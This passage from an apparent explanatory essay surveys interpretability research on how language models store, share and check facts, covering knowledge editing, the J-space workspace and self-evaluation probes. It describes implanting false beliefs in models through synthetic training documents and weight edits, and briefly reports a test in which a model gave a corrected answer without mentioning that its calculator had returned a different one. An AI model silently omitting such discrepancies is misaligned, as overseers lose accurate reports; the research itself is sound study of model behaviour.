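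Elazar and colleagues also included a baseline that always gave the most common answer for a relation, whatever the subject. It was perfectly consistent but right only 23.1% of the time. A high consistency score is therefore no evidence that a model checks its facts, though a low score is better evidence that checking is absent or ineffective.

These percentages are dated, because BERT is tiny by current standards and fills in blanks instead of writing answers. In 2026, Pres and colleagues still describe factual consistency as a prevalent problem, but their position paper doesn't give updated percentages.

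Elazar and colleagues also trained BERT with an extra penalty for giving different answers to paraphrases, and its consistency improved even on relations they hadn't used in that training. This counts against an extreme version of separate recall, in which every relation has an entirely separate route through the network, because training on some relations then shouldn't have helped with others. But the model may have partly learned to fall back on common answers, as the baseline does.

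### Facts that work in one direction

A model that learns from its training text that Ada Lovelace's mother was Annabella Milbanke answers correctly when asked who Lovelace's mother was, but may fail when asked who Milbanke's daughter was. Berglund and colleagues named this the reversal curse in 2023. Pres and colleagues cite it as an example of the incomplete logical generalisation that persists even in the largest models.

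The lookup-table account of recall makes the failure easy to understand, because learning the fact adds something to Lovelace's entry and nothing to Milbanke's. The order of names in the training text also produces this failure. When a sentence names Lovelace first, training adjusts how the network predicts "Milbanke" from "Lovelace", but the network never has to predict "Lovelace" from "Milbanke". It would have to learn that from sentences that name the mother first.

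This is strong evidence for the separate-recall view of how facts are stored. The two sentences express the same fact, but a model seems to need to store it separately in each direction.

It is weaker evidence about checking. A model that has no entry for Milbanke's daughter has one fact and a gap, not two facts that disagree. If it fills the gap with a plausible wrong name, a check could catch the mistake only if the model also recalled who Lovelace's mother was at the same time. The question doesn't mention Lovelace, so even a very good comparison mechanism might never receive that fact.

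### Changing a fact and following the consequences

If facts are stored separately, researchers should be able to change one without changing what follows from it. After the edit by Meng and colleagues, for example, GPT-2 XL might say the Space Needle is in Paris but still recommend taking the Seattle monorail to reach it. Cohen and colleagues (2023) called the consequences of an edit its ripple effects.

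It isn't always clear what should follow from a false fact. If the Space Needle is in Paris, someone may have moved it, or Paris may have hosted the 1962 World's Fair. To deal with this, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, wrote several paragraphs for each false fact describing a world in which it was true, including background and likely implications. One of their 24 facts was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They then tried three ways of implanting the facts in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and tested whether the consequences followed.

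Their first method was a prompt that asserted the false fact as persuasively as possible. The second was AlphaEdit, which directly alters particular weights, like the technique Meng and colleagues used, but is newer. AlphaEdit works only with short statements about a subject, so the researchers broke the description of each imagined world into single-sentence edits. Third, they had a language model write 40,000 documents set in the imagined world, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers, and trained Llama on them together with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

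The researchers wanted to know whether Llama would use the false temperature without a reminder. So they asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how fast the ovens wear out.

The direct edits did badly throughout. They often implanted one aspect or consequence of a fact without the rest, even though the researchers had edited many sentences about the same imagined world. The book comparison predicts this, since correcting some pages doesn't correct the others.

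Training on documents worked much better. Llama used the false temperature in its code and estimates, and a model trained to treat gravity as an inverse cube force even changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. Most of the implanted facts also survived when the researchers told the model that it had been trained on something false and should answer from first principles. Facts given to Llama only in a prompt mostly did not survive such challenges.

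This seems to count against the separate-recall view, since it is unclear why training on cake recipes would change a maintenance budget if each fact were stored separately. One possible explanation is that the documents changed many stored facts at once. They covered background and implications as well as the central claim, so the model could have learned much of the surrounding detail directly. Slocum and colleagues found that the variety of the documents was an important reason for the success, and that training on paraphrases of the original description produced less generalisation. If a single internal record had controlled all the answers, changing it should have needed less variety. However, varied documents may also be a better way to teach a model that something is a fact and not a passage to repeat.

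On this reading, the trained model's answers were consistent with each other because the 40,000 training documents were. The model could produce them without having to compare the new baking temperature with its stored facts about ovens.

### When the old fact survives

The most striking case in the study is the model trained on a false inverse cube law. It used the false law to solve physics problems, but when the researchers showed it a text that stated the law and asked what was wrong, it could identify the law as false. So the network still contained the correct law, and the model retrieved it when asked to criticise but not when asked to calculate. This is a better example than any intervention in the banana experiment of one model storing conflicting versions of a fact and recalling them separately.

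Less outrageous falsehoods replaced the original facts more thoroughly. The researchers trained a linear probe on ordinary true and false statements and applied it to the implanted facts. The probe mostly classified the false statement as true and the original fact as false, except when the falsehood was among the most egregious. If training had only stored the falsehood alongside the original fact, the probe should still have classified the original as true. In a stricter test on a smaller Llama model, the researchers trained new probes to distinguish implanted falsehoods from true statements. These probes could distinguish most of the falsehoods, but not the most plausible ones. Slocum and colleagues warn that even a successful probe may have detected something other than disbelief, such as a trace of the unusual wording in the synthetic documents.

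The researchers implanted six false facts in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to write out its reasoning, and told it to look for contradictions with its other knowledge. Letting it reason for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens, also made almost no difference to how often it gave the false answer. In one case, it wrote that 350°F is common advice and considered both temperatures, but still gave the false answer of 450°F.

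In this case, the model wrote down both temperatures, compared them, and chose the wrong one, probably because training had given that one more support. This result weakens the argument that contradictions show models never compare their facts.

### Other explanations for the same failures

A model can also contradict itself when both answers draw on the same representation. Suppose its vector for the series *Homeland* gives "Showtime" a score of 3 and "HBO" a score of 2, however the question is worded. The phrase "premiered on" adds nothing to either score, so the model answers "Showtime". But "originally aired on" adds 2 to "HBO", perhaps because the two often occurred together in training, and the model answers "HBO" by 4 to 3. The information about *Homeland* is the same both times, but the network uses it differently. BERT's inconsistent answers could have arisen this way, and so could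 the two verdicts on gravity, if a request for criticism changes how the model uses what it has stored.

Failed edits are ambiguous too. Hochman and colleagues found that recall is redundant, so a network may have several copies of a fact or several routes to it. An edit to one of three copies could change the answer to a direct question while the network still uses the other two to work out the consequences. That would be a kind of separate storage, but only of copies of one fact, so it wouldn't show how different facts relate to each other. The edit might also poorly reproduce what the model learns in training. A vector that makes "Paris" the most probable next word needn't contain everything the network normally uses to work out what is near a building in Paris. The edit could then fail even if the network stores facts in a shared format, because it wrote only part of the fact.

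The results are therefore stronger evidence against a tidy database than for separate recall. In a database with one entry per fact, changing an entry changes every answer that uses it. Language models evidently don't work like that, at least not reliably. But there are many possibilities between that database and Batson's book, and most of the results are consistent with something in between.

### What separate recall predicts

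If a model recalls two related facts separately, its errors on them should be independent, after accounting for how well it has learned each. Suppose a model gives the right death year for 80% of a group of equally obscure Victorians and the right age at death for 70%. With separate recall, it should get exactly one of the two right for 38% of them (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7). The share should be lower if both answers depend on one internal encoding of the person, because a fault in that encoding would tend to make both answers wrong. Effectively checking the two facts against each other would also lower it.

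The comparison has to use people who are about equally familiar to the model, because familiarity alone makes answers agree. BERT-large's answers matched for 65.2% of pairs of wordings when at least one wording of the fact got a correct answer, and for 48.1% when none did.

A sharper test would be to alter only the route by which a model recalls the colour of bananas, so that it completed "The colour of a banana is" with "red". If facts are stored and recalled separately, the model should still answer "No" when asked whether bananas are red, and should show no internal sign of a problem while it writes "red". If recall and judgement read the same encoding, changing that encoding should change both answers. If the model evaluates its own answers, it might still write "red", but with internal activity that marked the answer as doubtful. Kamath and colleagues changed the colour that reached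 the judging heads and left recall alone, so their experiment can't show which of these outcomes would occur.

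## The view that facts pass through a shared internal format

If a model converts its facts into a common format, its components could compare them, but the format alone would not show that any component does.

The main evidence for a shared format comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published in July 2026. They searched several Claude models for representations that a model could put into words, whether or not it was about to do so, and found that these representations also take part in reasoning the model never writes down. They call this part of the activations the J-space, after the Jacobian matrix they used to find it.

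### Reading words from an activation

A small change to the residual stream vector at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ shifts the final-layer vectors at that position and at later ones. The Jacobian is a matrix that gives the resulting shift for any such change.

A Jacobian from a single prompt mixes two things: the model's general tendency to say a word when a certain activation is present, and whatever this prompt happens to do with that activation. If the prompt asks for the first letter of a country's name, for example, an activation that encodes France will mostly raise the score for "F". Gurnee and colleagues isolated the general tendency by averaging over many contexts:

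$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,t' \ge t,\,\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

The average covers positions $t$, positions $t'$ from $t$ onwards, and 1,000 prompts resembling the text used to train the model. To read an activation, they multiply it by this matrix and then apply the model's usual final steps:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

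Here norm is the rescaling step and $W_U$ is the fixed matrix that produces the logits. The output is a ranked list of words that the activation would, on average, make the model more likely to say now or later. When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to copy a sentence about a painting while silently evaluating 3² − 2, the list showed "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones, although the model wrote only that sentence.

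Hernandez and colleagues had used the same kind of approximation to map a subject to one attribute, such as a musician's instrument. The new method applies it to everything the model might say, giving each token in the vocabulary its own direction in the residual stream. The J-space consists of activations that can be built by adding a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25. It never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in the model's activations, so most of what the network encodes lies outside it.

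The method also misses some of what a model could put into words, because it has directions only for single tokens. "Blackmail" is more than one token, so it shows up as the fragment "black".

### Replacing France with China

To find out what the rest of the network does with a concept, the researchers exchanged it for another. If $v_s$ and $v_t$ are the directions for the original and the replacement, and $V$ is the matrix with these two columns, then

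$$c = V^{\dagger}h, \qquad h_{\text{patched}} = h + V(\sigma(c) - c)$$

The vector $c$ records how much of each direction the activation contains, and $\sigma$ swaps the two amounts. An activation with five units of France and one of China would end up with one unit of France and five of China. The rest of the activation stays the same.

Gurnee and colleagues made this swap at every position, over a band of middle layers, in prompts that asked for different facts about France. The model gave Beijing as the capital, Chinese as the language and Asia as the continent. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that the model also gave the yuan as the currency. Anthropic argues that if Claude kept a separate copy of the country for each kind of question, the swap would have changed at most one of these answers.

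That is a good argument about the country, but it doesn't settle how the model stores facts about it. Hernandez and colleagues found that, for some relations, the network roughly applies a separate matrix to each. If it does this, the swap would change every answer even though no calculation uses another's result. The experiment shows that several recall processes accept the same input.

It is also a clear case of consistency without checking. Beijing, Chinese and Asia fit together because a single edit produced all three. The word "France" was still in the prompt, but the network did not use it to reject Beijing. This isn't an entirely fair test, since the swap had also overwritten much of what the middle layers encoded about France.

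The larger test gave weaker results. The researchers used 16 functions, four each for countries, months, animals and number words, and made 12 swaps for each function. The answer that fitted the replacement became the model's most probable output in 76 of the 192 trials (40%). When they doubled the amount they subtracted and added, this rose to 101 trials (53%).

Swaps worked much better for countries than for any other category. At normal strength, 42 of the 48 country swaps succeeded, compared with 34 of the 96 month and animal swaps combined and none of the 48 number swaps. When a swap failed, the model usually kept its original answer. Failures were most common when the original concept had been only weakly present in the J-space, so they don't suggest that the model noticed and resisted a false input. The researchers offer two explanations for the failed number swaps: the model may compute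 with small integers outside the J-space, or it may represent them in directions that don't match their tokens.

The network's weights give separate evidence of sharing. In the middle layers, the next MLP layer amplified a J-space direction up to about ten times as much as a random one. The researchers also switched off the 1% of middle-layer attention heads that best copy these directions between positions. This changed the model's most probable next token at only 5% of positions, but it cut the model's success rate at identifying concepts injected into its activations from 54% to 9%. A transformer therefore has attention heads that can bring two concepts from different places in a text to a position where later layers could compare them.

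### Using an answer that the model never writes

A two-hop question depends on an intermediate fact that appears in neither the question nor the answer. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to get from webs to spiders and from spiders to eight. Gurnee and colleagues found "spider" in the J-space, and when they replaced it with "ant", the model answered "6".

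Across 50 such prompts, replacing the intermediate produced the matching answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three models tested, and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediates took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answers did, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth, so the model seems to have used the intermediate before it had the answer. This makes it less likely that the swap changed the answer directly, which could have happened if the direction for "spider" contained some of the direction for "8".

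They then tested whether the J-space matters more than the rest of the activation. For each intermediate, they averaged the activations over prompts that implied it in different ways, and subtracted the average over all the intermediates. This gave a representation of the concept that didn't depend on their new method. They split it into a J-space part, which typically explained 10 to 15% of its variance, and a remainder. Over 90 two-hop prompts, they got these results:

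| What the researchers swapped | Answers that followed the swap |
|---|---|
| The J-space part | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the J-space held fixed | 6% |

The remainder had little influence on the answer when the researchers prevented it from changing the J-space in later layers, so most of its effect came through those changes.

Lindsey and colleagues had found a similar chain in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), using features instead of J-space directions. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". Replacing the Texas features with California ones changed the answer to "Sacramento". They also found a direct path from Dallas to Austin that skipped the Texas features. As with other redundant routes,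 the network could add the two results without comparing them. Shared intermediates don't make this reasoning reliable either, since models still fail many two-hop questions when they can recall both facts.

Arithmetic is the most useful example for the question of checking. Given "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the model computed 21 and then 42 before reaching 49. When the researchers replaced 42 with 63 in Sonnet 4.5, the probability of 70 rose sharply, because 63 + 7 is 70. When they replaced 21 with 63, the probability of 133 rose instead, because 63 × 2 + 7 is 133. In both cases, the later steps continued the calculation from the substituted number.

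But the prompt still contained 4 and 17, which don't add up to 63, and the network could calculate 4 + 17, so it had the information it needed to recognise the mistake. The researchers repeated the swap throughout the upper half of the network, which would have overwritten 21 if a component had restored it. A later component could still have lowered the score for 133, but if one did, it didn't lower it enough to prevent the jump.

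### One fact in several languages

The shared format also works across languages. When Gurnee and colleagues asked a model in Chinese for the opposite of "small", the English words "big" and "bigger" appeared in the J-space before the model gave the Chinese word for "big". When the researchers replaced the English words with "long" and "longer", the model answered with the Chinese word for "long". "Chinese" also appeared in the readout, as if the model recorded the answer's language separately.

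Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku the same question in English, French and Chinese. They found shared features for smallness and for opposites, along with features specific to each language that helped determine the language of the answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku also shared a larger proportion of its features between languages than a smaller model did.

Models often answer the same question differently in different languages, though, which we wouldn't expect if all languages used the same facts. Qi, Fernández and Bisazza (2023), in *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models*, found that larger models were more accurate in most languages but no more consistent between them. When they inserted a new fact in English, it carried over only to languages that already tended to agree with English. The models they tested are old and much smaller than Claude,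 but the results show that a multilingual model doesn't necessarily use one set of facts for all its languages.

Two studies from 2025 looked for the cause inside the network. In *Lost in Multilinguality*, Wang and colleagues found that multilingual models encode facts in a language-independent format through most of their layers and switch to a specific language only near the end. That switch often went wrong, so a model could answer correctly in one language and incorrectly in another. In *Paths Not Taken*, Lu and colleagues also traced some errors to the translation of an English answer back into the language of the question. In other cases, a non-English question didn't activate strongly enough the mechanism that recalls the fact in English.

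If the model recalls the right answer and then mistranslates it, a check in the shared format would find nothing wrong, because the error occurs afterwards. A check could also fail if the question never properly triggers the English recall mechanism, because the fact that could expose the mistake may not be available. Contradictions between languages are therefore compatible with a shared format, but they show that the model uses it for only part of the process of answering a question.

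### What still works without the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues gave the model passages in one language, such as Spanish, and asked it to continue the passage, name its language, answer a question that depends on the language, or say whether the language changes partway through. They replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while the model processed the question.

After the swap, the model said the Spanish passage was in French. When asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. Across eight passages, its answers to these two kinds of question changed to match the swap on essentially every trial. But the model still continued the Spanish passage in Spanish and detected a French sentence that the researchers had inserted.

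This is a form of anomaly detection, and it worked even though the J-space now represented the surrounding language as French, the same language as the intruding sentence. If the model had relied on that label to find a mismatch, the swap should have hidden the mismatch. However, the swap affected only the question. The model could have noticed the change of language while reading the passage, possibly with some help from the J-space, and retrieved the result later.

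Ablation is a better test of that possibility because it affects every position. The researchers found the ten strongest J-space directions at each position and removed them over a band of layers, sparing any word the model was likely to say next so that they wouldn't simply delete the answer. They measured the effect on fourteen tasks, including these:

| Tasks on Sonnet 4.5 | Result of the ablation |
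|---|---|
| Multiple-choice knowledge questions, finding the odd one out, extracting an answer from a passage, classifying sentiment, judging whether a sentence is grammatical | Scores stayed at or near normal, even in the heaviest version |
| Two-hop questions, open trivia questions, analogies, translation, summaries, simple ciphers, sonnets | Scores fell well below those of an intact Haiku 4.5 |
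| School maths problems | Written-out solutions survived much better than direct answers |

The model could still find the odd one out and judge grammar after its most active J-space contents were removed. Finding the odd one out requires some kind of comparison, and so does judging grammar if the words have to agree. So at least some comparisons don't depend on this shared format, and a model could in principle check facts elsewhere too. But such simple comparisons may use specialised circuits, like the attention heads that Kamath and colleagues found for matching a banana with its colour. A network seems unlikely to have a specialised circuit for every pair of facts that might conflict.

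The experiments don't clearly separate facts that pass through the shared format from facts that bypass it. The researchers describe one-step factual recall as independent of the J-space, and the multiple-choice results support this. Yet the ablation made answers to open trivia questions worse, and the France–China swap changed answers about capitals, which also take only one step. One possible explanation is that the options in a multiple-choice question help the model recognise the answer, while an open question requires the model to produce it. Trivia questions may also describe their subject without naming it, which would make them more like two-hop questions. The swap shows that the J-space can influence recall, but not that recall needs it.

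Information can also move into the J-space when a question calls for it. To continue a passage with lines of even width, a model must track how many characters are in each line. The researchers found almost no numbers in the J-space while the model did this, and swapping numbers there didn't affect where it broke the line. When they asked the model how long the line was, numbers appeared there, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties changed the answer from 46 to 65. A model might similarly encode a fact that conflicts with its answer but make it available for comparison only if the user asks about it.

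The result for school maths has a simpler explanation. A model that has written out its intermediate results has less need to keep them in the J-space, which cannot hold much.

### How many facts fit at once

At a typical position, about 25 J-space directions are active, but many of them correspond to related ideas. To measure how many separate ideas the J-space could hold, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model long lists of words. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those the model had read appeared in the readout at any comma across all the middle layers, and only one or two appeared at a single layer. When the list was 80 animals, nearly all of them appeared after the first few items, including those the model hadn't read yet. The J-space probably represented the category rather than 80 separate words.

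A component can compare two facts only if both reach it at the same time. Lovelace's years and her age are closely related, so they may fit together more easily than a random pair of words. But calculation seems to leave less room for other content. When the researchers told the model to think about citrus fruits while evaluating 3² − 2, the two tasks rarely appeared at the same token. When one was present, the other was also present only 9% of the time, compared with 29% in a shuffled control. The answer to the calculation reached the top of the readout in 72% of trials, down from 95% when the model only had to calculate.

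The J-space also tends to settle on one interpretation. The researchers blended the input vectors for two countries and put the blend into sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In the early layers, the activation reflected the mixture. From a little over a third of the way through the network, it usually represented one country or the other, even when the blend was nearly equal. Settling on one interpretation helps the model produce a coherent answer, but the model can check competing possibilities against each other only if they last long enough to be compared. If the same thing happens when the model recalls two conflicting answers, the conflict could disappear without being evaluated. However, the experiment used ambiguous input, so it doesn't show what happens to conflicting facts from memory.

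To detect an impossible age, the network would also have to match each fact to the right person. A readout might contain 1815, 1852, 1791 and 1871, the birth and death years of Lovelace and Charles Babbage, and the network would have to compare Lovelace's age with her own years, not his. The readout is only a list of words, and Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that it can't show how the model binds concepts together. The model may well encode those relations in a way the method misses.

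### Signs that a model monitors its own output

Developers first train a language model to continue text, then post-train it to behave as an assistant. Gurnee and colleagues compared the model before and after post-training and found that, afterwards, the J-space also included reactions to the model's own behaviour. For example, when the post-trained model was playing a character, "fictional" and "disclaimer" often appeared in the J-space at the start of its turn.

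In the experiment closest to a factual check, the researchers wrote the beginning of the model's response and let the model continue. In one condition, the opening stated something false, such as the wrong capital city. Words associated with conflict, including "false" and "although", were common in the J-space immediately afterwards, in both the base model and the post-trained one. The post-trained model then corrected itself or ended its turn in nearly every case. It argued for the incorrect opening only 3% of the time, a figure that also covers openings in which a third person expressed an obviously wrong preference.

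This looks a lot like checking one fact against another. The wrong capital was in the text, the right one presumably came from memory, and the model corrected itself. But the researchers didn't remove the conflict words to see whether the corrections would stop, so the correction could have come from a process elsewhere in the network, with the J-space merely reflecting it. The model also reacted only after the mistake was written, so the result is little evidence of whether a model can reject a wrong capital before writing it.

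When the opening instead committed the model to an option it didn't prefer, the word "BUT" appeared strongly in the post-trained model's J-space, much more strongly than in the base model's. Yet the post-trained model still argued for that option in 88% of cases, so an apparent objection in the shared format doesn't always change the output.

Another experiment shows that a concept in the J-space can help suppress an answer. The model read a sentence that implied France without naming it, and was asked to name a country the sentence did *not* describe. When the researchers removed the direction for "France" from the early part of the J-space, the model wrongly named France about five times as often. After the same removal, it could still name France almost as well when asked which country the sentence described. So some process used the concept to keep the model from saying it. A check between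 facts would need a similar ability to suppress an answer, but here the model suppressed it because of an instruction, not a conflict between facts.

The model may also have monitored its attempts not to think about something. When researchers told the post-trained model to copy a sentence without thinking about a concept such as the Golden Gate Bridge, words beginning with "fail" appeared in its J-space in 93% of trials, compared with 17% for the base model. The researchers call this interpretation speculative because they didn't show that the words came from the failure to suppress the thought rather than from the instruction alone.

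In one transcript from Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, researchers had rigged a calculator to return 492 when the right answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the difference. It may have compared the two numbers and rejected the calculator's, or it may have worked out 491 itself and given that answer because it had the higher score. The word "secret" appeared in the J-space just after the wrong result, which suggests that the model registered something unusual but doesn't show which of these happened.

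### Whether sharing amounts to checking

The idea of a shared format has a counterpart in global workspace theory, a theory from neuroscience. It holds that specialised processes in the brain work mostly separately, and that information becomes conscious when a common workspace makes it available to all of them. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory, wrote *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), one of several commentaries that Anthropic invited. They distinguish two properties that a machine would need to be conscious: global availability and self-monitoring. A system has global availability if it can select a piece of information and use it flexibly. Self-monitoring includes evaluating its own states and detecting its errors.

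They regard the J-space as good evidence of global availability. They think the base model has global availability but doesn't seem to monitor itself, and they describe the signs of self-monitoring after post-training as preliminary. The distinction between availability and monitoring applies to facts too, because a workspace can make the wrong capital for a country available to every component that needs it without any of them detecting the error.

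Dehaene and Naccache also had reservations about the comparison with the brain. In their first draft, they objected that the evidence didn't show the sudden, all-or-nothing entry into the workspace that they expect based on human experiments. Gurnee and colleagues then added the test with blended countries, which partly answered this. The brain's workspace can also keep information active through feedback loops, which a forward pass lacks, so a brain could return to a doubtful conclusion and revise it before speaking.

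The same set of responses, *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), includes Neel Nanda's independent replication of some of the findings. Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, used an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. The replication is valuable because outside researchers can't repeat the main experiments on Claude, but it doesn't show that every result holds for other models.

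Sharing can even make some errors harder to detect. After the France–China swap, the capital, language and continent were all wrong for France but agreed with each other, so comparing them would not have revealed the error. The network could have caught it only by using information that the swap hadn't changed, such as the word "France" in the prompt. Checking works best when the facts come from at least partly independent sources.

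Separate recall routes could supply independent versions of a fact, and a shared format could allow those versions to be compared. The J-space experiments give good evidence that different computations can read the same concept, but they don't identify a component that takes two recalled facts from the J-space and responds to whether they agree.

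## The view that models evaluate their own answers

On the self-evaluation view, language models can catch some of their mistakes without comparing two recalled facts, because they have another way to tell when an answer is doubtful. People sometimes do something similar when they know that a name is wrong before they can remember the right one. Researchers have looked for this ability before and after a model answers, and when someone asks whether it meant what it wrote.

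### Recognising a name

Developers train assistants to admit when they don't know something. A model can do this only if its internal activity differs between people it can answer questions about and people it can't. Lindsey and colleagues found such activity in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model answered "basketball" when they asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declined to answer the same question about Michael Batkin, a name it didn't recognise.

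The researchers found that the model refuses by default. When a user asks it a question, features that lead to "I can't answer" become active, and a familiar name activates other features that suppress them. "Michael Batkin" didn't activate these suppressing features, so the model refused. When the researchers activated them artificially, the model stopped refusing and claimed that Batkin played chess.

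*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) had found something similar in Google's Gemma 2 models. Some directions in the activations responded to athletes, films, cities and songs that the model could recall facts about, and others to ones it couldn't. Steering with these directions made the model refuse questions about well-known entities or invent details about unknown ones. The directions came from the base model but also controlled refusals in the chat version, so post-training probably reused an existing mechanism.

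These features respond to how familiar the name is, which isn't the same as whether the model can answer the question. When Lindsey and colleagues asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous paper on image classification that he didn't write. They suggest his name was familiar enough to suppress the refusal, even though the model couldn't recall any of his papers. When they asked for a paper by their co-author Joshua Batson, whose name is less familiar, the model declined.

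*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) points out that this mechanism seems to operate separately from the ones that retrieve facts about the entity. That would explain how a model can recognise Karpathy but say nothing correct about his papers.

Ada Lovelace's name is also familiar, so the circuit would let a model answer a question about her age at death whether it was about to write 36 or 46. The circuit changes the output without comparing two facts or evaluating the answer. It could still prevent some contradictions by stopping a model from guessing about unfamiliar people.

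It is unclear how often models rely on this circuit. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation from their method for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from those successes.

### Confidence that can contradict the answer

A model can catch the wrong age only if it has a signal that depends on its answer. The obvious candidate is the probability it gave that answer. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) uses a distinction from neuroscience to explain a limitation of this signal.

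In a first-order system, one signal both selects the answer and determines how confident the system is in it. Suppose a model gives 46 a probability of 0.5 and 36 a probability of 0.3. If the program always picks the most probable token, the model answers 46 with a confidence of 0.5. Rechecking the same probabilities can't lead it to prefer 36, because 46 still has the highest one.

A second-order system also has a partly separate signal that evaluates the answer after the system chooses it. After the model wrote 46, this signal might favour 36 by 0.6 to 0.2, which would be a reason to change the answer.

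Kumaran and colleagues go further and argue that a first-order system can't detect errors at all, which seems too strong. A low probability already indicates doubt, so a system could flag every answer with a probability below 0.6 as a possible mistake. In their data, the probabilities of the answer tokens distinguished right answers from wrong ones about as well as the model's stated confidence did. A first-order system can therefore flag an answer as doubtful, but it has no basis for preferring another one.

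### Asking a model to mark its own answers

Kumaran and colleagues tested for a second-order signal in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, using 7,227 questions from the trivia collection TriviaQA. The model first gave a short answer without any reasoning and rated its confidence in one of ten categories, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". In a new prompt, the researchers showed it the question and its answer and asked whether the answer was correct, allowing only Y or N. Finally, they showed it the question, the answer and its verdict, and asked what it believed the correct answer was.

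Gemma endorsed 98% of its right answers, but also 68% of its wrong ones. Out of 1,000 questions, it would get about 755 right and 245 wrong, and it would reject about 15 of the right answers and 78 of the wrong ones. A rejection is good evidence of a mistake, since about 84% of the rejected answers are wrong. An endorsement is much less informative, because Gemma would endorse the other 167 wrong answers.

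Accuracy rose from 75.5% on the first attempt to 79.2% on the second. Gemma changed 97% of the wrong answers it had rejected and 27% of the wrong answers it had endorsed. The endorsed answers made up 328 of the 856 wrong answers it changed, so the verdict strongly affected whether Gemma changed its answer but wasn't the only influence. About a third of the new answers were right, with little difference between the two verdicts.

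The experiment doesn't show that the improvement is entirely due to self-evaluation. Gemma's first answers had to be brief, while its second answers often included reasoning, so it may have done better partly because it had room to work the answer out. Grading may also have contributed. Another model, GPT-4o, graded both attempts, and its grades agreed with a simple text comparison for 93.2% of the first answers and 83.8% of the second. Agreement could have fallen because longer answers are harder to match by their exact words, but longer answers also give a lenient grader more to accept. Lenient grading of a small share of the answers could account for much of the 3.7-point gain.

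### Predicting the verdict from a line break

The more important evidence comes from linear probes trained on Gemma's residual stream. In the prompt that asked for a verdict, the researchers recorded the vector at the line break between Gemma's answer and the words "Verify your answer". They chose this position because an earlier study by some of the same researchers had found that the vector there influences a model's stated confidence.

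The request to verify comes after the line break, so if the vector at the line break encodes an evaluation, the network must have computed that evaluation before the request. However, the prompt already contained the finished answer, so the vector shows what the network does when it reads an answer, which isn't necessarily what it does when it produces one.

Kumaran and colleagues measured the probes with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It has a simpler interpretation than its name suggests. Suppose a probe gives each answer a score $s$, and higher scores predict an endorsement. Then, ignoring ties,

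$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{endorsed}} > s_{\text{rejected}})$$

for one endorsed and one rejected answer picked at random. A probe that guesses gets 0.5, and one that always ranks the pair correctly gets 1. If three endorsed answers score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and two rejected answers score 0.5 and 0.2, there are six possible pairs. The endorsed answer has the higher score in five of them, so the AUROC is 0.83.

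The table gives the results for Gemma's wrong answers. The behavioural measures are the model's stated confidence and the probability of its answer. To predict whether a correction would succeed, the researchers also used the strength of the model's verdict.

| What the researchers predicted | Behavioural measures | Probe at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the model would endorse a wrong answer | 0.715 | 0.958 |
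| Whether a changed answer would be right | 0.475 | 0.614 |

The probability of the answer tokens, which reflects how strongly the model favoured an answer while writing it, barely predicted whether the model later rejected a wrong answer (0.530). This is the best evidence for a second-order signal, because a first-order system should be more willing to reject answers it had barely preferred.

A probe starts with an advantage because it can use thousands of numbers, while there are only two or three behavioural measures. The researchers tested each probe on questions it hadn't seen in training, and found that the words and lengths of the questions and answers predicted the verdict with an AUROC of only 0.564. They also had Gemma answer each question 20 more times to estimate how reliably it knew the answer. Controlling for this estimate didn't remove the probe's advantage in predicting whether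 Gemma would change an answer or get it right, so the probe wasn't just recognising hard questions.

But 0.958 measures how well the probe predicts the model's verdict, not how well the model detects errors. Gemma endorsed 68% of its wrong answers, so a probe that predicted its verdicts perfectly would accept those answers too. Across all the questions, the probe's score correlated at 0.91 with the strength of the verdict and at only 0.46 with whether the answer was right. The vector mostly encodes the verdict the model is about to give, which is often wrong.

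The result for corrections is much weaker. Given one successful and one failed correction, the probe would rank them correctly about 61% of the time (0.614). Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the vector encodes whether the model has the knowledge to fix its mistake, but this score supports at most a faint trace of that information. Qwen 2.5 7B, a smaller model from Alibaba, did slightly better, with 0.679 for the probe and 0.575 for behaviour.

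In another task, Gemma had to say whether one statement implied another, contradicted it, or did neither. A probe trained on successful trivia corrections reached only 0.547 on this task, while a probe trained on the task itself reached 0.862. If Gemma has a signal that it can correct an answer, the signal seems to take a different form in different tasks.

### Restoring a lost verdict

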